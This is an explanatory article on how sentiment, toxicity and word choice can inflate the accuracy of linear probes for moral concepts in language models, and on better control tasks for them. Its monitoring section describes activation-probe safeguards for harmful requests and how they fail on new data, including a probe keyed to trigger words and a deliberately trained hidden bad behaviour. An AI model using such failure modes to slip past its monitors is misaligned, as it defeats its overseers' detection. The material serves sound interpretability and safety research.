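# Sentiment, toxicity and word-choice confounds in probes for moral concepts

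## What a moral probe measures and how something else can earn its score

A moral probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to separate text about wrongdoing from text about acceptable or neutral conduct. Training the probe does not change the language model. Interpretability researchers use moral probes to study whether a model represents moral distinctions, and at what depth in the network. AI companies use similar probes to detect harmful requests.

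The accuracy of such a probe is hard to interpret because people usually describe bad acts in unpleasant, harsh or negated language. Tone and word choice are surface correlates of the moral label, which means they tend to occur with it but don't define it. A probe that detects only a surface correlate, and not wrongness itself, could still classify most of a test set correctly.

### From labelled sentences to an accuracy score

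A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation.

Researchers start building a moral probe with sentences that have moral labels. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The pairs cover the six categories of moral concern in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) takes its scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements about duty, justice, virtue,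 consequences and common sense.

The researcher then runs each sentence through the model and reduces its activations at one layer to a single vector, h. Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all tokens. Another common choice is to keep only the last token's activations, which can carry information about the whole sentence because they are computed from the earlier tokens as well. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared both methods with a learned weighted average and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. With averaging, every word contributes to h, so a single harsh word can shift the vector for the whole sentence.

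The classifier is usually logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability that the sentence belongs to the "wrong" class, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences left out of training, classifying a sentence as "wrong" when p is above 0.5, and repeats the procedure at every layer. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, accuracy averaged over the 16 layers reached 96%. Xu and colleagues' probes on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached 95% on virtue scenarios and 84% on utilitarian ones.

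The weights w also define a direction in activation space. The probe scores a sentence by projecting its activation onto that direction, so people often call a probe's weights the model's "moral direction".

There is a simpler way to get a direction, with no training at all: take the mean activation of each class and subtract. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, set this method out for probes that separate true statements from false ones. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ as the two class means,

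θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p = σ(θ·h)

Marks and Tegmark prefer it because, when the data also vary along a feature that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from that feature and so misses the direction of truth. (The tilt helps when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and in that case they restore it by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix.) In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a moral direction this way from 48 sentences about good actions, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and 48 about bad ones, such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami.

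Subtracting one class's mean activation from the other's cancels whatever the two classes share on average and keeps everything else. Smuggling water and causing a tsunami differ in wrongness, and they also differ in how pleasant they are to read about. Models have a direction for pleasantness as well. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a vector for it that also comes from a difference of mean activations. Adding this vector to a model's activations detectably shifted the emotional tone of the text it wrote.

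### Wrongness, valence, sentiment and toxicity

Four properties tend to occur together in text about bad behaviour. Wrongness is the moral status of the act, which in practice means whatever the dataset's labellers judged wrong. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the described content is. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, as in the labels on product reviews. Toxicity is rude, abusive or hateful language, as judged by human raters or a toxicity classifier. Each of the following sentences separates at least one of these properties from the rest.

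| Case | Sentence | Wrong? | Valence | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kind lie | "I told Gran I still wore the jumper I had given away, and she beamed." | Mildly | Pleasant | Positive | None |
| A blameless accident | "A branch came down in the storm and broke the boy's leg." | No | Unpleasant | Negative | None |
| A polite fraud | "We are delighted to confirm your inheritance; kindly send the release fee today." | Yes | Pleasant | Positive | None |
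| Profane praise | "You absolute bastard, that was a bloody magnificent goal." | No | Pleasant | Positive | High |

Someone with a strict rule against lying would label the kind lie wrong, but someone who looks only at consequences might not. The fraud is indisputably wrong, but nothing in its wording is bad. To recognize the wrong, a reader has to infer that the inheritance does not exist.

Valence and sentiment are the hardest two to tell apart, but they can differ. The phrase "a beautifully made film about a famine" has positive sentiment and grim content. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) had three language models label tweets about politicians for sentiment, emotional valence and opinion of the politician. The sentiment labels agreed far better with the valence labels than with the opinion labels. But on a second set of tweets, which people had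 labelled for valence, the models matched those labels slightly better when asked for valence than when asked for sentiment. Data with sentiment labels are therefore a usable but imprecise stand-in for valence.

Wrongness and valence are much harder to separate in real datasets. In the two sets of 68 sentences on which Cho and colleagues tested their moral direction, ratings of morality and valence correlated at r = 1.00. This perfect correlation calls for some caution, because the ratings came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and there are no human ratings of valence to check them against. But even when Cho and colleagues tried to break the link by writing pleasant circumstances around bad acts and unpleasant ones around good acts, the correlation fell only to 0.57 in one set and 0.67 in the other.

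In one sentence from one of their pairs, a market trader has a miserable morning, sells almost nothing, and runs after an old man who has overpaid. In the other, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the old man's extra money. Claude rated the first trader's conduct 7.0 and the second's 2.8, but gave both sentences a valence of 5.0.

Controls that leave out valence do not help much. Cho and colleagues first checked their direction against human ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather, and found no correlation. The direction therefore does not respond to just any scale, but none of these properties varies with morality, so they then examined valence separately. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) has the same gap. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of the six moral foundations and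 found an average cosine similarity of 0.26 between their directions, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The six directions clearly share something, which may be morality or the emotional charge common to all six kinds of wrongdoing. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control for emotional charge is still missing.

### Ninety per cent without reading wrongness

Suppose a test set holds 100 sentences, divided like this:

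| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 45 | 5 |
| Permissible | 5 | 45 |

A probe that responds only to pleasantness, and labels every unpleasant sentence wrong, scores 90%. It correctly classifies the 45 unpleasant wrongs and the 45 pleasant permissible acts, and misclassifies all ten atypical sentences. If each cell held 25 sentences instead, the same probe would score 50%, which is chance level.

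Because a coin scores 50% when the two classes are the same size, raw accuracy flatters a probe. Above-chance accuracy corrects for this:

above-chance accuracy = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

Above-chance accuracy is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score, and negative for a probe that does worse than guessing. The pleasantness probe has an above-chance accuracy of 0.8 on the first set and 0 on the second. When the classes are unequal in size, the larger class's share of the examples replaces 0.5 as the baseline, because always guessing that class gives that accuracy.

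When the label and its correlate are both yes-or-no properties that split the data in half, a probe that reads only the correlate has an accuracy equal to the correlation between the two, if accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1. Here both are 0.8. The same rule gives a rough sense of how much Cho and colleagues achieved with their rewritten sentences. Their ratings are graded, but for yes-or-no properties like these, a correlation of 0.57 would let a probe that reads only pleasantness score about 78%.

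The total score on the lopsided set cannot identify what a probe reads. Three imaginary probes make the point:

| Probe | 45/5/5/45 set | 25 in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only pleasantness | 90% (0.80 above chance) | 50% (0) |
| Reads wrongness, errs on one sentence in ten in every cell | 90% (0.80) | 90% (0.80) |
| Right on all typical sentences and on 60% of atypical ones | 96% (0.92) | 80% (0.60) |

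On the lopsided set, the pleasantness probe scores the same as the wrongness probe. The mixed probe scores higher than both, so anyone choosing by test score would choose a probe that depends partly on tone.

Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong sentence higher than a randomly chosen permissible one, counting ties as half. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it because it needs no cut-off between "wrong" and "permissible", but it does not correct for confounding. The pleasantness probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the lopsided set and 0.50 on the even one.

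Looking at the atypical cells separately would expose the problem if they held enough sentences. But a researcher who sets aside a fifth of this dataset for testing can expect about two atypical sentences among the twenty, so researchers need to write such sentences on purpose.

### Does the probe read a correlate, and does the model represent wrongness?

A model may represent wrongness even if a probe fails on the atypical sentences. The probe is only one way of reading the activations, and its training may have produced a bad one.

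Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on a correlate of the concept even when the concept alone is enough to classify every training example correctly. In their setup, the concept and its correlate occupy separate coordinates of the activation. The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples. (Logistic regression approaches such a classifier if it trains long enough on data that a flat boundary can separate.) If a probe uses only the concept, and the correlate also points the right way for the examples nearest the boundary, then giving the correlate a little weight moves those examples further away. This increases the margin, so a classifier that maximises the margin will use both.

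A example with two coordinates shows how a probe for wrongness can come to rely on unpleasantness. Let wrongness and unpleasantness each be +1 or −1, and let the training set contain only typical sentences, at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses wrongness alone has a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally raises the margin to √2, about 1.41, so training that maximizes the margin settles on equal weights. A wrong but pleasant sentence, at (+1, −1), then scores exactly zero, and the probe can't classify it. Adding an atypical sentence to the training data may not fix this. A blatant wrong in pleasant surroundings, say at (+3, −1), is already as far from the boundary as the typical sentences are, so adding it leaves the boundary where it was. Only milder atypical sentences, which lie closer to the boundary, change the probe.

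Real moral probes leave plenty of room for this. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained 2,049 parameters on 64 sentences. Many different boundaries fit so few points perfectly, and the labels alone cannot settle which one the probe ends up with. (Random-label control tasks measure how much a probe can fit without any help from the concept.)

Difference-of-means probes go wrong in a different way. Suppose a model represents wrongness and unpleasantness perfectly, on perpendicular axes, with unpleasantness s times as strong. In the lopsided set, average wrongness is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, a gap of 2, while average unpleasantness is +0.8s and −0.8s, a gap of 1.6s. The probe uses these gaps as weights, so a wrong but pleasant sentence, at (1, −s), scores 2 − 1.6s², which is negative once s exceeds about 1.12. If the model encodes unpleasantness just an eighth more strongly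 than wrongness, the probe misjudges all ten atypical sentences and sorts the whole set by pleasantness, even though the model represents wrongness perfectly.

Applying an existing probe unchanged to sentences in which the correlate and the label disagree tests whether the probe detects the correlate. Finding out whether the model also represents wrongness takes a separate experiment, which trains a new probe on data in which the correlate carries no information about the label, as in the set with 25 sentences per cell, and checks whether it beats chance on fresh examples. Marks and Tegmark did something similar for truth. They trained probes on statements about cities together with their negations, so that a feature such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China" would help on one half of the data and hurt on the other. A good result from the new probe doesn't change what the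 old one detects. A poor result doesn't show that the model fails to represent wrongness, since the model may hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

### What depends on the answer

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists judging alignment or safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probes, because a model may hold information that it never uses. This objection applies when a moral probe is used as evidence about a model's values. Confounding also undermines the more basic claim that a model with a clear moral direction inside it has at least learned right from wrong. If the probe detects pleasantness, its accuracy shows only that the model can tell pleasant text from unpleasant text, which any model that can sort film reviews by sentiment can do.

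Accuracy can also be blind to what a model has learned about morality. Reblitz-Richardson took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B and trained three copies further: one on fables and fairy tales, one on flat declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on the writings of Darwin. The best layer of the moral probe then scored 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750. Anyone comparing the three models by probe accuracy would have found no trace of the moral instruction. (The three did differ in how much random noise the probe could tolerate, the measure that the paper proposes as a supplement.)

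The other use is monitoring. A text monitor has a second language model read the first model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor is a probe on the first model's own activations, which the model has already computed, so the probe adds very little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token while the model is still writing. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyber attacks into the public versions of Gemini. In the simplest design described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe averages w·h over all tokens and triggers a safeguard when the average passes a threshold.

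A probe can catch harm by detecting something that correlates with it, but it can fail when the harm appears without that correlate. A monitor's operator may not care which of the two the probe detects, as long as it catches the harm. Barez and colleagues make a fair case for this attitude, pointing to a simple probe that detected a hidden, deliberately trained bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. In *False Sense of Security*, however, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones and found that good test results did not carry over to new data. The probes got more than 98% right on test data from the same sources, but mostly failed on malicious requests from other collections. One of them, on Llama-3.1-70B, fell from 99.4% to 0.5%. Those collections contain only malicious requests, so the probe missed 199 out of every 200, and 50% is not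 the baseline for guessing. Wang and colleagues traced the failures to trigger words and habits of phrasing.

Suppose an insurer uses the pleasantness probe, which scored 90% on its test, as a moral monitor to look for fraud in 10,000 messages. Of these, 9,900 are honest reports of crashes and burst pipes, and 100 are cheerful, courteous attempts at fraud. The probe flags every honest report and misses all 100 fraud attempts.

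## Random-label control tasks and what they miss

A probe with enough adjustable weights can also score well by memorising the label of each training example, without learning any property that the examples share. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and seeing how well it does. Researchers still use this check widely, but a moral probe that relies only on tone will pass it.

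### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang's main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe takes the activation for a word and assigns the word one of 45 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, an early language model, and the training data were about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of tagged English text.

To build the control task, they drew a random tag for every word type, meaning every distinct word in the vocabulary, and gave all its occurrences that tag. If "dog" drew the tag for prepositions, it counted as a preposition in every sentence. They then trained a fresh probe on the same activations with the random tags, tested it on new sentences, and subtracted:

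selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Grammatical information does not help a probe predict random tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its activation and match it to the tag that word had in training. Most words recur, so the memorised tags also apply to the test sentences. The best possible score is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

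| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the large multilayer probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

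The method is still current. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses it, again with one random tag per word type.

### Shuffled labels for sentences

A moral probe classifies whole sentences, and most sentences occur only once in a dataset, so a sentence given a random label in training usually doesn't appear again in the test set. Researchers instead shuffle the real labels across the sentences, which keeps the two classes the same size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does this for probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In that paper, a probe counts as successful only if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and at least 5% higher on average.

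Shuffling sentence labels does not measure memorisation when the training and test sets have no sentences in common. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a control probe then gains nothing on the test set from memorising its training items. A probe with 2,049 parameters and 320 training sentences, like one of Reblitz-Richardson's, can fit almost any labelling of those sentences perfectly, but it will get about 50% on new sentences with shuffled labels. So will a probe with a million parameters. Selectivity is then accuracy minus about 50 points, which adds no information beyond the accuracy figure. Hewitt and Liang distinguished their control from earlier tests that gave every example its own random label, and shuffled sentence labels are much closer to those earlier tests.

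Shuffling the labels does show whether a score could be luck, which is a worry with small test sets. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies this test to probes on models of brain recordings, with 100 shuffles for each. A probe that distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people scored 0.860, and no shuffle did as well. One that distinguished Alzheimer's from another dementia scored 0.670, but nine of the 100 shuffles matched or beat it (p = 0.099). The paper adds that these tests do not establish "freedom from other confounding".

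### High selectivity from tone alone

Shuffling the labels cuts all their links to the text at once, including those with wrongness, pleasantness, word choice and sentence length. A probe that depends on any of these will do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that a moral probe has found wrongness, although Barez and colleagues write in their survey that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

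In the lopsided test set, 90 of the 100 sentences are either unpleasant and wrong or pleasant and permissible, so a probe that detects only pleasantness scores 90%. Retrained on shuffled labels, it gets about 50%, which makes its selectivity 40 points. A probe that detects wrongness but misclassifies one sentence in ten has the same selectivity. Even a classifier that doesn't use a language model can pass. One that only counts words gets 86% on Reblitz-Richardson's moral pairs, which would give it a selectivity of about 36 points.

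*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) clearly over-interprets its shuffled-label control. Its probes predict correctness in medical question answering with AUROCs between 0.710 and 0.770. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC was 0.488, from which the paper concludes that the probe detects correctness and not "spurious structure". But if, for example, correct answers tended to come from easier questions, a probe that detected only difficulty would also fall to chance when the labels were shuffled.

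Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, compared their probes with two controls. The probes predict five facts on which people base judgements of blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or could have foreseen the outcome. In all five models tested, the probes consistently beat the first control, probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance. The second control was a classifier trained on short strings of characters from the scenarios, without any activations. The probes beat it across most layers in three of the models, but the paper reports no such lead for the two smallest. The shuffled-label control alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

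Xu and colleagues ran no random-label control on their ETHICS probes, and consider their tests with paraphrased scenarios more informative.

### What the control score measures

Hewitt and Liang's original version has a different problem. It assumes that a language model cannot have represented random labels, so any accuracy on them must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed in *Probing via Prompting* that this is mistaken. Instead of a separate classifier, they trained a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the input, to make GPT-2 itself produce the right tag. This method reached 94.28% on part-of-speech tagging but also 74.48% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 19.80 points, against 40.81 for logistic regression. The difference suggests that prompting does more of the learning itself.

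A second experiment suggested the opposite. On a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights, which has learned nothing about language, prompting got 13.14% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. Logistic regression still got 38.84%, so it was learning more by itself. To resolve the contradiction, Li and colleagues ran the control task on the reset model too. Prompting's accuracy fell from 74.48% on the trained model to 7.66% on the reset one, and logistic regression's fell from 48.75% to 35.76%. Neither would have fallen if control accuracy depended only on the probe, so the trained model was evidently helping, probably by making it easy to tell one word from another.

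Hewitt and Liang's results fit this explanation. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. A gap in selectivity between two layers or two models may therefore reflect how easily a probe can identify words rather than how well either represents the property of interest. Shuffled sentence labels avoid this problem only because control accuracy stays near 50% for every model.

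### Controls that keep the suspected correlate

A control can be much more informative if it leaves the suspected correlate in place and randomises the rest. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built two such controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the activation at each reasoning token, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. A linear probe learned to predict which of these copies would lead to the correct answer.

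Position was the obvious confound, because activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often. A probe could do well just by estimating an activation's position and predicting the success rate there. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising positions. A second control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. This keeps each position's exact success rate but randomises which questions succeed there, so a probe can learn only the success rates.

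| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

For Llama, a probe can partly identify the position an activation came from (a score of 0.615), but position helps little in predicting success (0.552). Position cannot explain the probe's lead of 0.284 over the within-position shuffle. All 50 probes had a positive lead, though Qwen's was only 0.042 on one causal judgement task.

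As a control, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shuffled labels among tokens with similar properties, such as frequency and length, to check whether those properties explained how well a probe could read word categories from a model's output weights. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves how often each label occurs at each position. On its bracket-matching task, the control probes' average accuracies ranged from 0.2415 to 0.2432, close to the 0.2423 that position alone gives.

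### Shuffling moral labels within bands of equal sentiment

For a moral probe, sentiment could take the place of position. This is a proposal, since no published study of moral probes appears to have run such a control. It would go as follows:

1. Score every sentence for sentiment, using human raters or a classifier separate from the model under study.
2. Sort the sentences into bands narrow enough that those in the same band are about equally positive or negative.
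3. Shuffle the moral labels within each band, separately for the training and test sentences. A band with 45 wrong acts and 5 permissible ones keeps those numbers.
4. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels, test it on the shuffled test labels, and repeat with many shuffles.

After this, a text feature can predict the labels only through its correlation with sentiment. In the lopsided set, with one unpleasant band and one pleasant band, a new probe that detects pleasantness still scores 90%, which is a much more demanding baseline than 50%.

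The test also cannot distinguish the probe that reads wrongness with 10% errors from the pleasantness probe, because both score 90% and neither beats the control. A variant that can distinguish them keeps the original probe without retraining, shuffles only the test labels within bands, and scores the probe again. The table gives the expected results for the three imaginary probes from the previous section.

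| Probe | Real labels | New probe, all labels shuffled | New probe, labels shuffled within bands | Original probe, test labels shuffled within bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only pleasantness | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Reads wrongness, errs on one in ten in every cell | 90% | 50% | 90% | 75.6% |
| Right on all typical sentences and on 60% of atypical ones | 96% | 50% | 90% | 85.2% |

The 75.6% is the probe's expected accuracy on the shuffled labels. In the unpleasant band, the wrongness probe flags 41 of the 50 sentences, or 82%. After the shuffle, each sentence in that band has a 90% chance of being labelled "wrong", so the expected accuracy is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. The percentages are reversed in the pleasant band, which gives the same expected accuracy.

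If a real probe does no better than the retrained control, sentiment alone could account for its score. The variant without retraining tests whether it does. If the score does not drop in that variant, the probe's answers are unrelated to the moral labels among sentences of equal sentiment.

If the real probe clearly beats the retrained control, it uses information besides the banded sentiment. That information may be wrongness, but it may also be toxic wording, negation or phrasing patterns in the benchmark. It could also be differences in sentiment within each band. If so, the probe's lead should shrink as the bands get narrower. Researchers could sort by toxicity as well as sentiment, but each band would then contain fewer sentences.

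If the retrained control also falls to about 50%, either sentiment is balanced across the moral labels in that dataset or the probe cannot read sentiment from those activations. Training a probe to predict the sentiment scores would show which explanation is right.

Cho and colleagues have come closest to this design, though they used a model's ratings instead of a probe's labels. The model's morality ratings correlated with its grammaticality ratings in one set of sentences and with its economic value ratings in another. When they used their rewritten sentences to control statistically for valence, the correlation with grammaticality fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and the one with economic value barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46. Valence therefore accounts for little of that overlap.

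However, their sentences would work poorly for the banded shuffle, which needs bands that contain both wrong and permissible acts. In the original sets, morality and valence correlate perfectly, so almost every band would contain only one kind of act, and shuffling would change nothing. The rewritten sets are more mixed, but dividing 68 sentences into five bands leaves 13 or 14 in each, and these must be split again between training and testing.

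## Morally loaded words and sentence pairs that avoid them

Words such as "betrayed" and "tortured" seldom appear in accounts of blameless behaviour, so a program that only counts words will often get the moral label right. The lexical floor for a set of sentences is this program's accuracy on that set, and a probe's lift is the probe's accuracy minus the floor.

Reblitz-Richardson measured both for moral probes on OLMo-2 1B and wrote a second set of sentences meant to keep the floor low. On that second set, the probe beat word counts by a wide margin, even on kinds of sentence that were not in its training data. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model works out from context whether an act is right or wrong. The probe's advantage over word counts is solid, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence because word counts are a weak baseline in that test.

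### Counting words

Most researchers compute the floor with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. This method turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary:

entry for word t in sentence s = (number of times t occurs in s) × log(N / nₜ)

Here N is the number of sentences in the dataset and nₜ is the number that contain t. Software packages vary the formula slightly. A word that occurs in almost every sentence, such as "the", gets an entry near zero, and rare words get large ones. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. This method ignores word order, so "The nurse warned the thief" and "The thief warned the nurse" produce identical lists.

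If a minimal pair is split between the training and test sets, a word-count classifier can score below chance even when the words are informative. For example, if it trains on "She betrayed the woman" and is tested on "She greeted the woman", it has learned to associate "woman" with the first sentence's label, which is wrong for the second. To prevent this, Reblitz-Richardson divided the pairs into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and always kept both halves of a pair in the same group. The scoring rule was max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy), which counts a classifier that is reliably wrong as informative. This rule slightly inflates the word-count scores, since a classifier that guesses at random on 100 sentences averages about 54% under it.

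When pairs are kept together, the two halves of a test pair may differ only in a word that training never included in either version. A word-count classifier then gives both halves the same label, which is right for exactly one of them. It therefore scores exactly 50% on such pairs, whatever the words mean. A floor of 63% corresponds to labelling both halves correctly in 26% of pairs and one half correctly in each of the others.

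### Standard pairs and compositional pairs

Each of the 240 standard pairs swaps one morally loaded word for a neutral one, such as "betrayed" for "greeted". Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples. Automatic filters checked them for length, similarity, telltale keywords and duplicates, and a language model screened the neutral sentences for accidental moral content. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that a probe can tell the two sentences in a pair apart using only the loaded word.

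The compositional set is an attempt to remove that shortcut. It has 200 hand-curated pairs in which the main verb stays the same and one or two milder words change. They fall into four categories of 50 pairs:

| Category | Example (moral / immoral version) | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | "She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother" | 0.64 |
| Target | "He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger" | 0.59 |
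| Consequence | He kept a secret "to keep his sister safe / hurt" | 0.61 |
| Role reversal | "The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner" | 0.57 |
| All 200 pairs | | 0.63 |

Every pair had to meet five rules:

1. The two halves differ in length by no more than two words.
2. Each half has between 8 and 20 words.
3. The halves share at least 60% of their content words, meaning words other than "the", "to" and the like. The count of shared content words is divided by the count in whichever half has more.
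4. Neither half contains any of 47 strongly negative words, such as "murder", "torture" and "stole".
5. No sentence occurs twice.

In the pair about lying, five of the six content words match ("lied", "parents", "younger", "brother" and "today"), an overlap of 83%.

The third rule conflicts with the purpose of the set. Changing the moral context usually changes several words, but 60% overlap in a short sentence allows only one or two word changes. Reblitz-Richardson went through about five rounds of rewriting to try to satisfy both demands, but a single changed word often still marks the difference, which is why the floor stays above 50%.

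The two sets also differ in what their labels mean. The standard set contrasts morally charged sentences with neutral ones, while the compositional set contrasts moral acts with immoral ones. Comparing the two sets therefore changes both the vocabulary and the distinction being tested.

### When each distinction appears in training

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 37 of the early-training snapshots that Ai2 has published for OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from the untrained network to step 36,000. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson also used two other sets of 210 pairs. One swaps a positive adjective for a negative one, as in "excellent food" and "terrible food", and the other pairs grammatical sentences with scrambled or ungrammatical versions. Onset is the first snapshot at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70.

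| Probe | Onset (step) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Grammaticality | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

Reblitz-Richardson interprets the onsets as a gradient in which the model first learns which words are morally loaded and later learns moral distinctions that depend on several words together. But the onsets also follow the floors exactly, with probes succeeding earlier on sets that are easier for a word counter. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that timing alone cannot show whether the model learned a moral distinction late or the dataset's words were less helpful.

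The early onsets are also weaker than they seem when the probes are compared with word counts. At step 1,000, the standard probe's average accuracy was 0.760, ten points below what word counts achieve on the same kind of pairs. The sentiment probe was also just below its floor at onset. In these two sets, reaching 0.70 means only that the activations have begun to carry word information in a form that a linear probe can use. The compositional probe exceeded its floor at onset by 8 points, but the paper's own rule requires at least 10.

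The order of the last two onsets is uncertain. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional experiment with four random splits of the data, the compositional distinction appeared at step 4,000 in two splits and at step 7,000, after grammaticality, in the other two. The grammaticality onset comes from a single split.

### How much of the score words alone can reach

Lift is awkward to compare between datasets because a high floor leaves little room above it. The standard probe's lift is 0.10, but no probe could have had more than 0.14. The compositional probe had 0.37 to gain and gained 0.14. A more useful figure is the share of the probe's above-chance accuracy that word counts reach by themselves:

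share = (floor − 0.5) / (probe accuracy − 0.5)

The ratio is 0.36 / 0.46, or 78%, for the standard pairs. For the compositional pairs, it is 0.13 / 0.358, or 36%, using the probe's best accuracy of 0.858.

These two percentages do not come from comparable measurements. The 0.960 behind the first is an average over 16 layers at step 36,000, after about 76 billion tokens of training. The 0.858 behind the second is the accuracy at the single best layer, layer 7, of the finished model, which had trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens. Published figures allow two fairer comparisons:

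| Share that words alone reach | Standard pairs | Compositional pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over layers, step 36,000 | 78% (probe 0.960) | 48% (probe 0.769) |
| Best layer, finished model | about 72% (probe about 1.00) | 36% (probe 0.858) |

The figure of about 1.00 comes from the six single-foundation probes in Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper. At layer 8, all six classified every test sentence correctly, though each was tested on only 16. On either comparison, words account for much less of the compositional score than of the standard one. When both figures are averaged over layers, the gap is smaller than the one between 78% and 36%.

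The low compositional plateau may also partly reflect how accuracy is summarised across layers. Both the compositional and the grammaticality probes levelled off at about 0.77, and Reblitz-Richardson asks whether the cause is the small model or the use of linear probes on averaged activations. The finished model's best-layer accuracy of 0.858 suggests that weak layers lower the average accuracy across layers, though that model has also had far more training. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the experiment on larger models to find the cause, but has not yet run the compositional probe on OLMo-3 7B.

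Vocabulary alone could explain 78% of the score, but this does not show that the probe gets 78% of its accuracy from vocabulary. The per-foundation probes also indicate that vocabulary matters. They already reached between 0.94 and 1.00 at the model's first layer, where each token has received information from the others only once, so the standard pairs evidently require little context.

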